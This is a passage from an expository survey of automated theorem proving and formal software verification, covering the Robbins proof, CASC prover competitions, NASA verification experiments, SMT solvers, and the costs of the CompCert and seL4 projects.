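n(n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y))) = n(x),

and applying n to both sides and cancelling the double negations leaves Huntington's equation.

In 1979 a student, S. Winker, took up a suggestion from Larry Wos to look for extra conditions that would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. The provers at Argonne easily confirmed several, including n(n(x)) = x and x + x = x. Winker then used ideas from the provers' searches to prove by hand that much weaker conditions are enough. One is that the algebra contains two elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C).

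EQP proved that every Robbins algebra contains elements x and y for which n(x + y) = n(x), which is Winker's condition. Its input was the Robbins equation and the denial of that condition, n(x + y) ≠ n(x) for all x and y. Any equation of the form n(s + t) = n(s) contradicts the denial, so Winker's lemma allowed the search to end at any of infinitely many equations instead of just one.

The search still needed special methods because, as Hurd explains, neither resolution with equality axioms nor plain paramodulation was efficient enough. EQP also simplified with known equations, as Otter does, and did not replace anything inside terms introduced by an earlier substitution. Its built-in commutative and associative laws save deriving every rearrangement of a sum, but they also let two sums match in very many ways. In Hurd's example, x + x + x and y + z + u + v have 1,044,569 different matches,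 which a heuristic in EQP cuts to 139. The heuristic can in theory make EQP miss a proof, though Hurd says nobody had seen this happen.

EQP could not yet write out its proofs in enough detail for a machine to check, so McCune used its proof to guide Otter to another proof of the same theorem. Otter wrote out every step, and a very simple separate program checked the result. He had Winker's lemmas checked in the same way. His journal paper, *Solution of the Robbins Problem*, no longer needs the lemma about n(C + D) = n(C). In that version, an EQP search finds elements with C + D = C, which is Winker's other condition, and also yields a direct derivation of Huntington's equation, so the finished proof could do without the human lemmas that had guided the search for it.

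Hurd calls this the first time a computer had found a checkable proof of a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove. McCune was modest about it, and told the *New York Times* that a computer was "just another colleague, one that is sometimes helpful, but often not".

The problem suited a machine unusually well. It has three short axioms and a one-line conclusion, with no definitions to unfold and no induction. The proof was hard to find because its steps are unintuitive, which gives an advantage to a program that can try steps for eight days without stopping.

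### The CASC competition

CASC, the yearly competition for automated provers, gives a better idea of how often provers succeed than one striking success does. *The CADE-19 ATP System Competition* (Sutcliffe, 2003) sets out the rules for the eighth competition, held that year.

Each prover starts from a single command, with the same settings for every problem, and nobody can help it after that. The organisers set a limit of at least 240 seconds of computing time per problem. When the competition begins, a program picks problems at random from the TPTP library. To stop provers from recognising problems, the organisers replace all the names in them with meaningless ones and shuffle the clauses. They also test each prover beforehand on statements that are not theorems. If a prover "proves" one, its developers must repair the prover or withdraw it.

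The main division consists of theorems in clause form, some with equations and some without. The tables that TPTP published for 2002 to 2004 give these scores for the winner, the runner-up from another team, and Otter:

| Year | Problems | Vampire | E-SETHEO | Otter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 175 | 158 (90%) | 145 (83%) | 60 (34%) |
| 2003 | 140 | 120 (86%) | 119 (85%) | 34 (24%) |
| 2004 | 200 | 180 (90%) | 174 (87%) | 37 (19%) |

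McCune entered Otter as a fixed baseline for measuring the progress of other provers, and it did not get worse over these years. He wrote in his 2003 entry that it had seen only minor changes since 1996 and that "we do not hope for Otter to do well". The competition tested Otter without a user's help, in its original automatic mode, which nobody had tuned to the library.

The competition problems get harder as provers improve, because a problem is eligible only if some of the leading provers can solve it and others can't. A prover that doesn't change can therefore score lower in later years. Vampire 5.0 won in 2002 with 90%, but the same version has 81% in TPTP's table for 2003. Vampire 6.0 won in 2003 with 86%, and TPTP recorded 79% for it a year later. Vampire's 90% is a share of selected problems that at least one leading prover could already solve, so it doesn't estimate the share of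 all theorems, or of all useful theorems, that Vampire could prove.

The ranking also depends on the kind of problem. In the division for pure equations, where the Robbins problem would belong, the specialised prover Waldmeister solved all 70 problems in 2002, averaging about three seconds each. Vampire solved 25 and Otter 17. In 2003 the old and new versions of Waldmeister each solved 56 of 70 problems, more than any other prover, and the old version won because it was slightly faster on average. Both versions solved all 37 problems that were already in the library, but only 19 of the 33 new ones. The prover E solved 25 of the old problems and 28 of the new. The new problems may have been of a type that suited E, but developers could also study the library in advance. The rules only forbade them to store information about particular problems or to tune for a few of them. According to the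 entries for E-SETHEO and its component DCTP, their developers had "no idea" whether their way of classifying problems broke this rule.

CASC scores are weak evidence of how well a prover will handle program proofs. TPTP includes some problems from program verification, but Denney, Fischer and Schumann (2005), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Automated Theorem Provers in Software Certification*, point out that more mathematical areas, planning and puzzles tend to dominate it. CASC's main division contains only true statements, whereas a verifier regularly faces conditions that are false because the program or an invariant is wrong. The rules also do not require a proof. In 2003 E-SETHEO answered "yes" to 119 problems and printed no proof for any of them, which is a problem if the answer is supposed to certify software.

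### Conditions from NASA software

A more direct test is to generate verification conditions from real programs and see which ones the provers can prove. Denney, Fischer and Schumann did this at NASA in *Using Automated Theorem Provers to Certify Auto-Generated Aerospace Software* (2004), and their longer 2005 paper added Otter and other provers.

Denney and colleagues worked with four programs of 431 to 1,157 lines of commented C code. One came from the attitude control system of the Deep Space One probe, one from a simulation of the Space Shuttle docking with the International Space Station, and two from the analysis of Hubble images. Two program generators produced the code from high-level descriptions. Denney and colleagues extended the generators to write the loop invariants as well, a step that usually needs a person. This was possible because a generator assembles programs from known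 patterns, and somebody can work out the invariant for each pattern once.

They also did not attempt functional correctness. They checked five narrower properties:

- every array access stays within the bounds of the array;
- every variable has a value before the program reads it;
- the program uses every sensor reading it receives;
- certain matrices are symmetric;
- the entries of certain vectors add up to one.

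This produced 366 verification conditions. Both papers report more than 25,000 proof tasks for each prover, which come from splitting these conditions and trying them in seven versions, from almost raw to heavily simplified. Each prover had 60 seconds per task.

The results for the second property, in the 2005 paper, show how much the simplification mattered. Each row of the table builds on the one before:

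| Preparation | Tasks | Otter | Spass | Vampire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| almost none | 164 | 6.7% | 72.6% | 8.5% |
| split into separate goals | 3,177 | 90.9% | 96.8% | 94.4% |
| logical simplification | 919 | 76.9% | 91.3% | 82.7% |
| arithmetic on constants | 790 | 84.8% | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| rules for arrays | 582 | 95.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |

The dip in the middle occurs because logical simplification finishes many of the easy tasks before they reach any prover, leaving tasks that are harder on average. The number of tasks Otter failed on still fell, from about 290 after the splitting to about 210 after the logical simplification and 25 at the end.

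In the first row, Vampire 6.0, the CASC champion of 2003, surprisingly proved only 14 of the 164 raw conditions, while Spass, which had not entered that year, proved 119. Denney and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the translation into clauses, which happens before the search begins. Spass uses an elaborate translator that simplifies as it goes and avoids producing exponentially many clauses. With the same translator, E-SETHEO proved 77% of the raw conditions for this property, while another version without it proved only 13%.

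With full simplification for all five properties, the older provers did almost as well as the newer ones. Summing the figures in the 2005 paper shows that Otter proved about 98% of the tasks and Vampire about 99%, compared with 19% and 90% in the 2004 CASC competition. The comparison slightly favors Otter, because its default settings were unsuitable and its developer supplied others, while the remaining provers ran untuned. Otter could also write out proofs that an independent program, Ivy, could check, which several of its faster rivals could not do.

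A program counts as certified only when all its conditions are proved, so 99% is not enough. Denney and colleagues concluded in 2004 that the provers could prove only about two-thirds of the conditions "out of the box", but that after aggressive simplification most provers could prove them all. In their own table, however, only one of the five prover versions, a variant of E-SETHEO, reached 100% for all five properties. The 2005 paper is more careful, reporting that a few hard conditions remained for almost all programs and properties, and that certification succeeded only after even more tuning.

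Two conditions, both for the property about sensor readings, had no proof because they were false. They were false because the original descriptions of the two flight-related programs did not use all elements of an initial vector. Denney and colleagues left these two conditions out of the success rates.

### Why shallow theorems defeated the provers

The conditions that the provers failed to prove were rarely deep. Denney and colleagues describe program verification as involving many proof tasks that are mathematically shallow but structurally complex, the reverse of the Robbins problem.

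A condition about one assignment carries annotations from all over the program, most of which have nothing to do with the assignment. These can be harmless, but Denney and colleagues write that they can also keep the prover from finding a proof, because it combines them with everything else. Splitting a condition into parts also helps. If the same assumptions imply ten separate facts, ten short searches are usually much easier than one search for all ten.

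Arithmetic causes trouble even when the numbers are tiny. Most of the provers could not calculate with integers and treated 5 and 3 only as two different names. The researchers supplied 44 general axioms and added others, such as 5 > 3, for the constants in each task. Some conditions stated only that an index from 0 to n must be one of the numbers 0, 1, ..., n. Their translation into clauses could become unmanageable even when n was 2 or 3.

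Arrays are worse, because each update adds a case to consider when reading an entry. When a program stores v at position i of an array and then reads position j, the result is v if i = j and the old content of position j otherwise. After two updates there are three possibilities for a read, and after 36 updates there are 37. If a program changes only the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix, one in which the entry in row k and column l always equals the entry in row l and column k, the matrix clearly remains symmetric. Swapping row and column leaves a diagonal entry where it is, and the other entries have not changed. But a prover working from the rules for arrays has to compare two reads, each with its own list of cases. For a 2×2 matrix with two updates, E-SETHEO found no proof. Spass found one, but failed with a 3×3 matrix or a third update. The NASA programs contained 6×6 matrices with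 36 updates, which give 37 × 37 = 1,369 pairs of cases.

The conditions about vectors whose entries add up to one involved induction. Denney and colleagues added the base case and the inductive step for such sums to their simplifier as two rewrite rules, and they acknowledge that such rules capture the central steps of some of the proofs.

The final simplifier has 61 rewrite rules, some of which address these difficult classes. The provers therefore achieved their high success rates with the help of a simplifier that people had prepared for these programs. For a new property, somebody would probably have to find out what the provers fail on and write more rules.

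### Calling automated provers from interactive ones

A person working with an interactive prover can set up the induction and unfold the definitions, then leave the remaining first-order goals to an automatic search. In *Integrating Automated and Interactive Theorem Proving*, Ahrendt, Beckert and colleagues describe automated and interactive proving as two directions that different communities had long pursued separately. One early link joined the automated prover 3TAP to KIV, an interactive system for verifying software. KIV's tactics reduced goals about programs to first-order formulas, and either the user or KIV's heuristics could then call 3TAP as another tactic to work on them.

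Sledgehammer, which Paulson built for Isabelle and Jasmin Blanchette and others developed further, made this arrangement routine. The user starts it on an open goal without further instructions. It picks facts that look relevant from Isabelle's library, translates them and the goal, and runs several automated provers in parallel. If one succeeds, Sledgehammer produces a line or two of proof script that replays the proof in Isabelle. Without this selection of facts, irrelevant assumptions would be a severe problem in Isabelle. In *Automated Reasoning for the Working Mathematician*, Avigad (2019) puts Isabelle's library at about 900,000 lines and the associated archive of proofs at 2.3 million.

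Avigad, a logician who has used several proof assistants, tried Sledgehammer on three theorems. It did best on the theorem that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. He had to set up an induction by hand and write an outline, and Sledgehammer filled in most of the details, including some he had not expected it to find. It helped little with the intermediate value theorem, where Isabelle's simpler tactics were more useful. The third theorem says that dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Avigad had already proved it by hand in Lean, and having Sledgehammer was "not a big advantage". Sledgehammer had trouble with sets and sums that involve bound variables, such as "the set of all x with ...", which are awkward to translate into first-order logic. When it failed, it gave no useful indication why.

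Experienced users also disagree about how useful Sledgehammer is. Paulson told Avigad that it had been indispensable when he transferred a large body of complex analysis and homology theory from another prover, and that he still didn't understand the mathematics. Two people new to Isabelle also found it very helpful. But Johannes Hölzl, Fabian Immler and Manuel Eberl, who together have formalised a great deal of analysis and number theory in Isabelle, rarely use it. Nearly everyone Avigad asked liked the more predictable tools, such as rewriting and linear arithmetic. These are mathematicians' impressions, not success rates, and people who know the library well may need less help finding the right lemma.

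### SMT solvers

An SMT solver has separate procedures for numbers and for arrays, the troublesome parts of program conditions. It uses these instead of searching for consequences of axioms about each subject. A central part keeps track of "and", "or" and "not".

Suppose a program stores v at position i of an array, and we want to prove that reading position j returns v whenever i ≤ j and j ≤ i. The solver assumes the opposite, so i ≤ j and j ≤ i are true but the value it reads is not v. Then it proceeds as follows:

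1. The procedure for arrays contributes the fact that either i ≠ j or the value is v.
2. The central part, which treats each basic statement as a mere letter, rules out the second alternative and concludes that i ≠ j.
3. The procedure for arithmetic finds that i ≤ j, j ≤ i and i ≠ j cannot all be true, and passes this back.
4. The central part has no combination left to try, which proves the claim.

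A first-order prover would need axioms for ≤ to reach the same result, and would combine them with every other inequality in the condition, whereas the solver calculates directly that 5 > 3.

In 2011 the developers of Sledgehammer extended it to call SMT solvers as well, with the same selection of facts. On most of their benchmarks the best SMT solver did better than the best first-order prover. This was notable because the problems came from ordinary Isabelle work, not from a collection chosen to favour arithmetic.

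Accepting a solver's "yes" without checking it is fast and convenient, but the verifier must then count the whole solver as part of its trusted base, meaning everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. Denney and colleagues had chosen rewriting over such decision procedures for their simplifier because an independent prover can check each rewriting step. Sledgehammer avoids the problem by having Isabelle repeat the proof.

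SMT solvers are also no longer guaranteed to reach an answer once a condition contains "for all". The assumption that a matrix is symmetric, for example, covers every row and column, and the solver uses heuristics to choose which ones to try. A proof that works today may therefore fail after an update to the solver. The solver's procedures also don't include induction.

Even so, SMT solvers became the usual engine of program verifiers. Dafny, for instance, sends its verification conditions to the solver Z3. The user writes the program, the specification and the invariants, and in good cases never sees a proof. ESC/Java, a checker for Java programs, already worked this way in the early 2000s. Its users still had to supply loop invariants and other annotations, which Denney and colleagues considered a substantial drawback. An add-on called Houdini guessed some of the invariants, but users still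 had significant work to do.

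## Project reports: what was verified and what it cost

In *Verification by Theorem Proving*, the slides for a talk at the annual conference on computer-aided verification, HOL's creator Gordon (2003) wrote that driving an interactive prover directly was mainly for "heroic proofs". Proving that a whole processor carries out its instructions correctly, for example, took about a year in ACL2, HOL or PVS. A newcomer could learn a new logic in a day but needed a month to learn to use a major prover effectively. For more common verification work, people used tools with a prover hidden inside, such as ESC/Java. Gordon concluded that proofs of full correctness, which many had thought impractical in the 1990s, had become practical, "though expensive".

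He also presented the opposite opinion, from a document by 0-In, a company that sold checking tools to chip designers: "Proofs have low value. Counter-examples have very high value." A counterexample is a concrete run in which the design goes wrong, so an engineer can see what to fix, while a proof leaves the design unchanged. The company predicted that teams who tried to prove their chips correct would miss their next deadline for sending a design to the factory and then go out of business.

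Gordon agreed that finding bugs has immediate value and thought it would get formal specification a "foot in the door". But a bug hunter doesn't know when to stop, whereas a proof covers everything in the specification. He wrote "false!" next to 0-In's claim that proof technology had made little progress, and he expected costs to keep falling as provers improved and computers got cheaper. He also quoted a senior engineer at an unnamed company who said his team did find bugs this way but that "the real value of formal verification is the assurance". Gordon conceded that Intel and AMD could afford such work while small companies would struggle, and he wrote that the field needed "more cost/benefit stories".

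### Why chips came first

Most of his stories at the time were about hardware. Paulson remembers Gordon explaining that hardware was simply easier to verify. A circuit has a fixed number of storage cells, no pointers, and no way to ask for more memory while it runs. Its specification also often exists before anyone thinks of a proof. A processor's manual, for example, lists what each instruction does. For floating-point numbers, which computers use to approximate real numbers, an international standard normally requires division to return the representable number closest to the exact quotient.

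Errors in chips are also expensive, because the manufacturer can't simply send out a new version. In 1994 Intel's Pentium turned out to divide some numbers wrongly. For 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727 it returned about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. Harrison (2006), in *Taking Theorem Proving Mainstream*, put the cost to Intel, by then his employer, at $475 million. He used the error to illustrate theorem proving's niche. People turned to theorem proving when an error would cost too much, or when mathematicians seriously doubted a proof. It had not become mainstream in either field, and he called it "hard work, even for a specialist".

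AMD was developing a competing processor, the K5. In 1995 J Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used ACL2 to prove that its division algorithm rounds correctly, and David Russinoff later verified other floating-point operations at AMD. Harrison came to the problem through his doctoral thesis, submitted in June 1996, in which he built up the real numbers, limits, derivatives and integrals in HOL. A proof about rounding needs some of this because it refers to the exact result, which the chip usually can't represent. At Intel he then applied HOL Light, his own version of the prover, to the company's floating-point algorithms.

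Gordon's *Automated Reasoning and Formal Verification* (2004) listed several complete processors verified since the 1980s, all of them academic designs. For Sun, HP, Intel, IBM, AMD and Rockwell-Collins, it listed only fragments. Its example of a complete commercial processor was the small ARM6. Graham Birtwistle in Leeds specified the instruction set, and Anthony Fox in Cambridge proved in HOL that the design implements every instruction. This took about a person-year. Gordon thought someone could have done it 15 years earlier, with much more effort.

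He also reported that ARM, whose processor Fox had just proved correct, was "unimpressed by time taken" and regarded verification as a form of debugging, not as assurance. This was close to 0-In's opinion.

### Software before CompCert

Software proofs of the period covered either very short programs or systems that few people used. In 1989 Computational Logic, the company in Austin where Boyer and Moore worked, published a stack of proofs made with Nqthm. The bottom layer was a microprocessor, FM8502, described down to its logic gates. The next was an assembler for a language called Piton, and the top was a compiler for a small part of the programming language Gypsy. Each proof shows that one layer correctly implements the layer above, so a property proved of a program in this small language also holds for the gates. At the same company William Bevier verified KIT, an idealised core of an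 operating system written in 320 lines of an invented assembly language.

Robert Boyer and Yuan Yu verified machine code for the Motorola 68020, a widely used chip. They described most of its instructions in Nqthm, compiled C programs with an ordinary compiler, and proved things about the resulting machine code, so they did not have to trust the compiler. They verified binary search, quicksort and 21 of the 22 functions in a standard library for handling text. Most of these have only one or two loops, so they are closer to the division program than to an operating system.

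The gap between such programs and the software people depended on prompted two proposals. Moore wanted the field to build and verify a practical embedded system, from the transistors up to the software. This would have repeated the Computational Logic stack with marketable components. Tony Hoare proposed a "verifying compiler", which would use automatic reasoning to check that the programs it compiles are correct.

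Shankar (2005), in *The Challenge of Software Verification*, reported on workshops that discussed Hoare's idea. The proposed effort was to produce a comprehensive theory of programming, a set of tools that automates it, and a collection of verified programs that replace existing ones and stay verified as they change. A tentative plan allowed 15 years, with the first five spent on "large theorems about small programs, small theorems about big programs" and the last five on large applications. The suggested targets included medical infusion pumps, file systems, separation kernels (which keep programs on one machine apart), the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. Shankar also reported that some people asked whether software was too diverse for a single programme, and some asked why the market should not decide.

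Measured against that plan, the two best-known projects of the following years, CompCert and seL4, belong in the middle of the range.

### CompCert: a verified compiler

A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions for a processor. If it makes a mistake, a proof about the source code no longer tells us anything about the program that runs. Xavier Leroy's CompCert translates a large subset of C into code for the PowerPC, a processor common in aircraft, and he wrote and verified it in Coq. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, proves a theorem of roughly this form:

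If CompCert turns the source program S into machine code M, and S does not go wrong, then M behaves as S does.

A program's behaviour is whether it finishes and the sequence of its inputs and outputs. A program goes wrong if it does something undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem does not cover such programs, because compiling them can change their behaviour. For example, if the source program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may drop the division. The compiled program then runs normally, although the source program would have gone wrong.

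CompCert may also refuse a program with an error message. Leroy points out that a useless compiler that refuses every program would satisfy the theorem. He relies on testing to show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

The translation goes through 14 passes and eight intermediate languages. Leroy proves for each pass that it preserves behaviour, and the proofs then combine into one for the whole chain. The hard part of each proof is finding the right relation between the program before and after the pass. One pass takes a program with any number of variables and fits them into the few registers of the processor. Consider

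```
a := x + 1
b := a · 2
c := b + 5
```

Nothing reads a after the second line, so a and b can share a register. If x is 3, then a is 4 and b is 8, and after the second line the shared register contains b's value, 8, and no longer contains a's. Leroy's relation therefore requires a variable's register to contain its value only if the program may still read that variable. Requiring this of every variable would rule out any sharing. He reports that with this relation in place, only a routine check of each kind of instruction remained. The relation plays the same part as the invariant of the division loop, and here too a person had to find it.

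Deciding which variables share a register is a difficult search problem. Leroy didn't verify the code that solves it, but he verified a small checker that inspects every solution and stops the compilation if the solution is wrong. HOL users separate search from checking in the same way when they call an outside prover.

According to Leroy, a user of CompCert still had to trust the formal descriptions of C and of the PowerPC instructions, the parser, the assembler and linker, the software that turns Coq functions into a running program, and Coq itself. He thought the language descriptions were perhaps the most delicate of these and Coq the least worrying. On a small set of test programs, CompCert's compiled code ran on average 12% slower than code from the standard compiler gcc at its second optimisation level.

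Industrial acceptance of CompCert took much longer than its proof. According to the project's website, the compiler was qualified in March 2026 for an on-board computer of the ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, the first time its use counted towards the certification of critical flight software. The qualification is described there as "a huge effort".

### seL4: a verified microkernel

*OS Verification*, by Tuch, Klein and Heiser, argued in 2005 that it was time to verify an operating system good enough for production, because provers had matured and microkernels had become popular. A microkernel is a small operating-system core that has full control of the machine and keeps other programs apart. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a prover.) Their group in Sydney designed a microkernel called seL4 and completed its main proof in Isabelle/HOL in 2009.

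The proof connects three descriptions of the same system:

1. An abstract specification, 4,900 lines of Isabelle, describes what each call to the microkernel does.
2. An executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool translates it into Isabelle from a prototype of 5,700 lines in Haskell, a functional programming language.
3. The C program, 8,700 lines, is what runs on the machine.

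The team proved that the C program refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one. One description refines another if it does nothing that the other forbids. For example, the abstract specification lets the microkernel run any program that is ready, whereas the executable one requires it to choose by priority. If programs A and B are ready and A has the higher priority, the abstract specification allows either, but the executable one allows only A, so the C program must also pick A, using its own queues. If every behaviour of the abstract specification is later proved to have some property, the C program has it too, and nobody has to look at the C code again.

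It also follows that the microkernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, whatever the programs running on it do, even if they are hostile. This depends on assumptions, which in 2009 covered the compiler, the hardware, 600 lines of assembly code, and 1,200 lines of C that run only when the machine starts. *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes proofs that the group added later. One shows that the binary code implements the C program correctly, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct. Others cover a faster route for messages between programs and the enforcement of access rights.

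Most of the labour went into invariants, which are statements about the microkernel's data that hold before and after every call. Some are simple, for instance that two objects in memory never overlap. Others are specific to seL4, such as the rule that if an object x refers to an object y, then y must contain a reference that leads back to x. The microkernel relies on this rule when it deletes y, because it has to find and clear every remaining reference to y. The team needed more than 150 invariants, many of them interrelated, and had to prove that every operation preserves all of them. The step from the abstract to the executable specification took eight person-years, 80% of which went into invariants. That is more than six of the eleven person-years the team spent on proofs specific to seL4.

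The proof was also a thorough way to find bugs. Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. None was deep, and most were typing errors, misreadings of the specification, or places that hadn't been updated, but many could have crashed the system or opened a security hole. The earlier proof about the design had already exposed the deeper mistakes. Heiser (2009) counted about 150 errors in the design and another 150 in the specification. These are the high-value counterexamples that 0-In had wanted, but finding them took years of proof.

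### Lines and person-years

The table compares the two projects at the time of their main reports. The CompCert line counts come from multiplying Leroy's percentages by his total of 42,000 lines of Coq.

| | CompCert | seL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Verified code | about 5,900 lines of Coq | 7,500 lines of C |
| Specification | about 4,200 lines | 4,900 lines |
| Proof | about 32,000 lines | 165,000 lines |
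| Lines of proof per line of code | 5 | 22 |
| Person-years | 3 | 11, or 20 with tools and libraries |

Leroy's three person-years include writing the compiler. Writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years on top of the proof.

The ratio of proof to code is four times as high for seL4 as for CompCert. One likely reason is that Leroy wrote CompCert as a set of mathematical functions inside Coq, so he could reason about them directly. The seL4 team had a C program that changes memory through pointers, so they first had to model how C does this. But the two projects moved at nearly the same speed, with 14,000 lines of Coq per person-year for CompCert and 15,000 lines of proof for seL4, not counting the tools.

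Published figures for both projects vary, mainly because the proofs kept growing. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Palmskog and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the engineering of large proofs, gives 35,000 lines for the original CompCert. By the time of *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011), CompCert had reached 50,000 lines and four person-years of work.

The counts for seL4 are more confusing. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) gives more than 150,000 lines. The project's website, Trustworthy Systems, gives 200,000, and *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (Gernot Heiser, on his blog microkerneldude, 2016) gives a quarter of a million.

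| Lines | Date | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| over 150,000 | 2009 | "the verification", according to Klein and colleagues |
| 165,000 | 2009 | the proofs of the two refinement steps |
| 200,000 | 2009 | the same plus framework, libraries and generated proofs |
| 250,000 | 2016 | "proof code", including later properties, according to Heiser |
| 480,000 | 2014 | specifications and proofs, according to Ringer and colleagues |
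| 1,000,000 | 2025 | all proofs around seL4, according to Paulson |

Heiser's figure is about half that of Ringer and colleagues, although it is two years more recent. Theirs includes specifications, but the specifications totalled only about 33,000 lines in 2009, so this can explain just a small part of the gap.

Estimates of the effort also differ. The often quoted figure of 25 person-years covers everything, including design, documentation and programming. Heiser's 2009 breakdown lists 12 person-years for verifying the microkernel and 10 for general tools, while the team's main report lists 11 and 9. A contributor to the seL4 mailing list described 25 as the number people quoted around 2012 and referred readers to the 2014 paper by Klein, Andronick and colleagues for an authoritative figure.

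### Is it getting cheaper?

The seL4 team expected a second microkernel of this kind to need only six person-years of proof, since the tools now existed. Programming would take another two, and the total of eight is about twice what a standard formula predicts for writing such a system without any proof. Heiser put the cost of the verification at $6 million and that of an evaluation at the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security, at $87 million. The second figure is an estimate based on an industry rule of thumb of $10,000 per line, applied to 8,700 lines.

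In 2016 Heiser still put the cost of verified software at two to three times that of ordinary software without special assurance. He blamed manual labour, since people had written almost all of the proof by hand and the correctness proof alone needed over 20 lines for each line of C. He thought shorter proofs per line of code or machine-generated proofs could reduce the cost. Gerwin Klein, who had led the seL4 proof, was less optimistic in *Proof Engineering* (2016). He cited a growing list of verified systems, including a compiler for ML, a file system that survives crashes and a web system for managing conferences, but he called formal verification "still far from mainstream" and "too expensive". Such projects were still research results that took several person-years or even decades, and few were verified down to the binary code.

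In December 2025 Amazon Web Services announced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small separation kernel for its cloud servers. Paulson, who worked on the project and admits to being biased, quotes Dominic Mulligan's announcement that it took three years and 260,000 lines of Isabelle. The team wrote the software from scratch in Rust, a language that already rules out many memory errors. They proved that a core subset meets its specification and keeps data confidential and intact. One can't work out the effort per line of code without knowing the size of the team and of the program. But 16 years after seL4, a company with ample computing power still needed a proof of about the same length.

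The seL4 proof covered 7,500 lines of C and took 11 person-years. Nearly all other software people run is longer. At the same rate, verifying a million-line program would take about 1,500 person-years, assuming the effort grows no faster than the code.

### How proof effort grows with size

The group behind seL4 later examined its own records to see whether the effort a proof takes can be predicted. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples et al., 2014) compares the person-weeks spent with the lines of proof produced in nine projects connected with the seL4 verification. The relationship was strong and linear for both whole projects and individual people, with twice as many lines taking about twice as many person-weeks.

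This is useful only if the length of the proof is known, and nobody knows it beforehand. Daniel Matichuk and colleagues therefore looked for a predictor that could be measured at the start. They compared the size of the statement with the size of its proof for 15,018 lemmas from seL4 and from a public archive of Isabelle proofs. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*, they consistently found a quadratic relationship. If a statement of size 10 has a proof of 50 lines, one would expect about 200 lines for size 20 and 800 for size 40.

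The two results suggest that a statement twice as large takes about four times as much effort to prove. They also suggest a reason to split large statements, because two proofs of 50 lines are shorter than one of 200. But this works only if the two halves are independent, and the invariants of seL4 show that the parts of a microkernel can be far from independent. The 15,018 data points are also single lemmas, so they don't establish that a program with twice as much code needs four times as much proof.

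Anyone predicting the size of a proof would also like to predict the size of the specification. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013) studied one system and found that the length of its formal specification correlated with the length of its code. Function points, which software managers use to measure what a system does for its users, were a poor predictor of either. In 2015 members of the group drew up a research agenda of more than thirty questions about the productivity of formal verification.

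### When the code changes

A proof is about one particular version of a program. Gordon had noticed in 2003 that design tweaks need "verification tweaks", and wondered whether companies might one day sell proof scripts made to order for them. By 2009 the seL4 team had some experience of what such changes cost:

| Change | Programming | Adapting the proof |
|---|---|---|
| local optimisation | small | small, roughly in proportion to the change |
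| new call that combines existing ones | one day | less than a person-week |
| interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| reply capabilities | less than 5% of the code | about one person-year |

The last row is the most instructive: adding reply capabilities to seL4 changed less than a twentieth of the code but took 17% as much effort as the original proof. In seL4, a capability is a token that gives a program the right to use some object. Reply capabilities are single-use tokens that the microkernel creates when a message arrives and deletes right after the answer. Before this change, the microkernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and many invariants depended on this. The team now had to establish those conditions in many new places. Some of them did not hold, so the team had to change the invariants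 and prove the changed ones again for the whole microkernel.

In contrast, the new address spaces and interrupts required few changes to existing invariants but many new invariants, which every old operation also had to preserve. The effort of verifying a change therefore depends more on how many invariants it changes or adds than on how many lines it changes.

Proof maintenance has since become a subject of its own. Ringer and colleagues describe proofs that break after seemingly unrelated changes, and survey tools that recheck only the affected proofs or help repair them. Klein and colleagues devote part of their 2014 report to maintaining the proof as seL4 evolved. *Adapting to demand* (Brecknell, September 2020) still listed multicore processors and the control of time among the current challenges for seL4. Multicore programs are harder to verify because two calls can run at once, and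 when one temporarily breaks an invariant, the violation may be visible to the other.

The seL4 team wrote that a complete proof saves work later, because programmers no longer have to fix bugs in the implementation, which otherwise account for a lot of changes. This applies only to the part of the system that the proof covers, and people have found errors outside it.

### Projects that nobody reports

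The people who reported these projects chose what to verify, and they chose or built software that suited the method. The designers of seL4 kept it small and made sure that other work almost never interrupts a call halfway through, partly because this made the proof easier. Leroy wrote his compiler in the prover's language. Neither project verified a large existing program as it stood, so their costs are probably lower than those of verifying an average program of the same length. The people were also unusual, since many had helped develop the provers or had used them for years. Gordon's month of training would not have produced a team with the same skill.

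Unfinished projects are mostly mentioned in passing in other people's papers. In the late 1970s, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles tried to verify the kernel of a secure version of Unix. In five person-years they completed 90% of the specification and 20% of the proofs, and the simplifications they needed made the system about ten times slower. Another project of that time, the Provably Secure Operating System, never completed a substantial proof about its code. In the 2000s, the VFiasco and Robin projects modelled a large part of C++ to verify a microkernel written in it, but verified little of the microkernel. Including such attempts would raise the average cost of a verified system.

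Mark Staples spoke about failure and reworked proofs in large verifications at a seminar in July 2012, according to the Trustworthy Systems page on proof measurement. The group's statistics, however, cover 15,018 lemmas that were all proved, so they can't show how many weeks people spent on statements that turned out to be false.

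## Studies of users: where the difficulty lies

A finished proof script omits the failed attempts, so to study those attempts researchers have to watch people use a prover, record what they type, or ask them.

Many people first blamed the difficulty of verification on the user interface. Paulson (2022), in *Thoughts on user interfaces for theorem provers*, recalls that when he joined the field in 1982, people often talked about how easy verification would be if provers had windows, icons and a mouse. By the mid-1990s HOL had several graphical interfaces. Aitken, Gray and colleagues (1995), in *Interactive Theorem Proving*, objected that their designers rarely had evidence for their choices, and set out to collect some.

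### Seven people and one theorem

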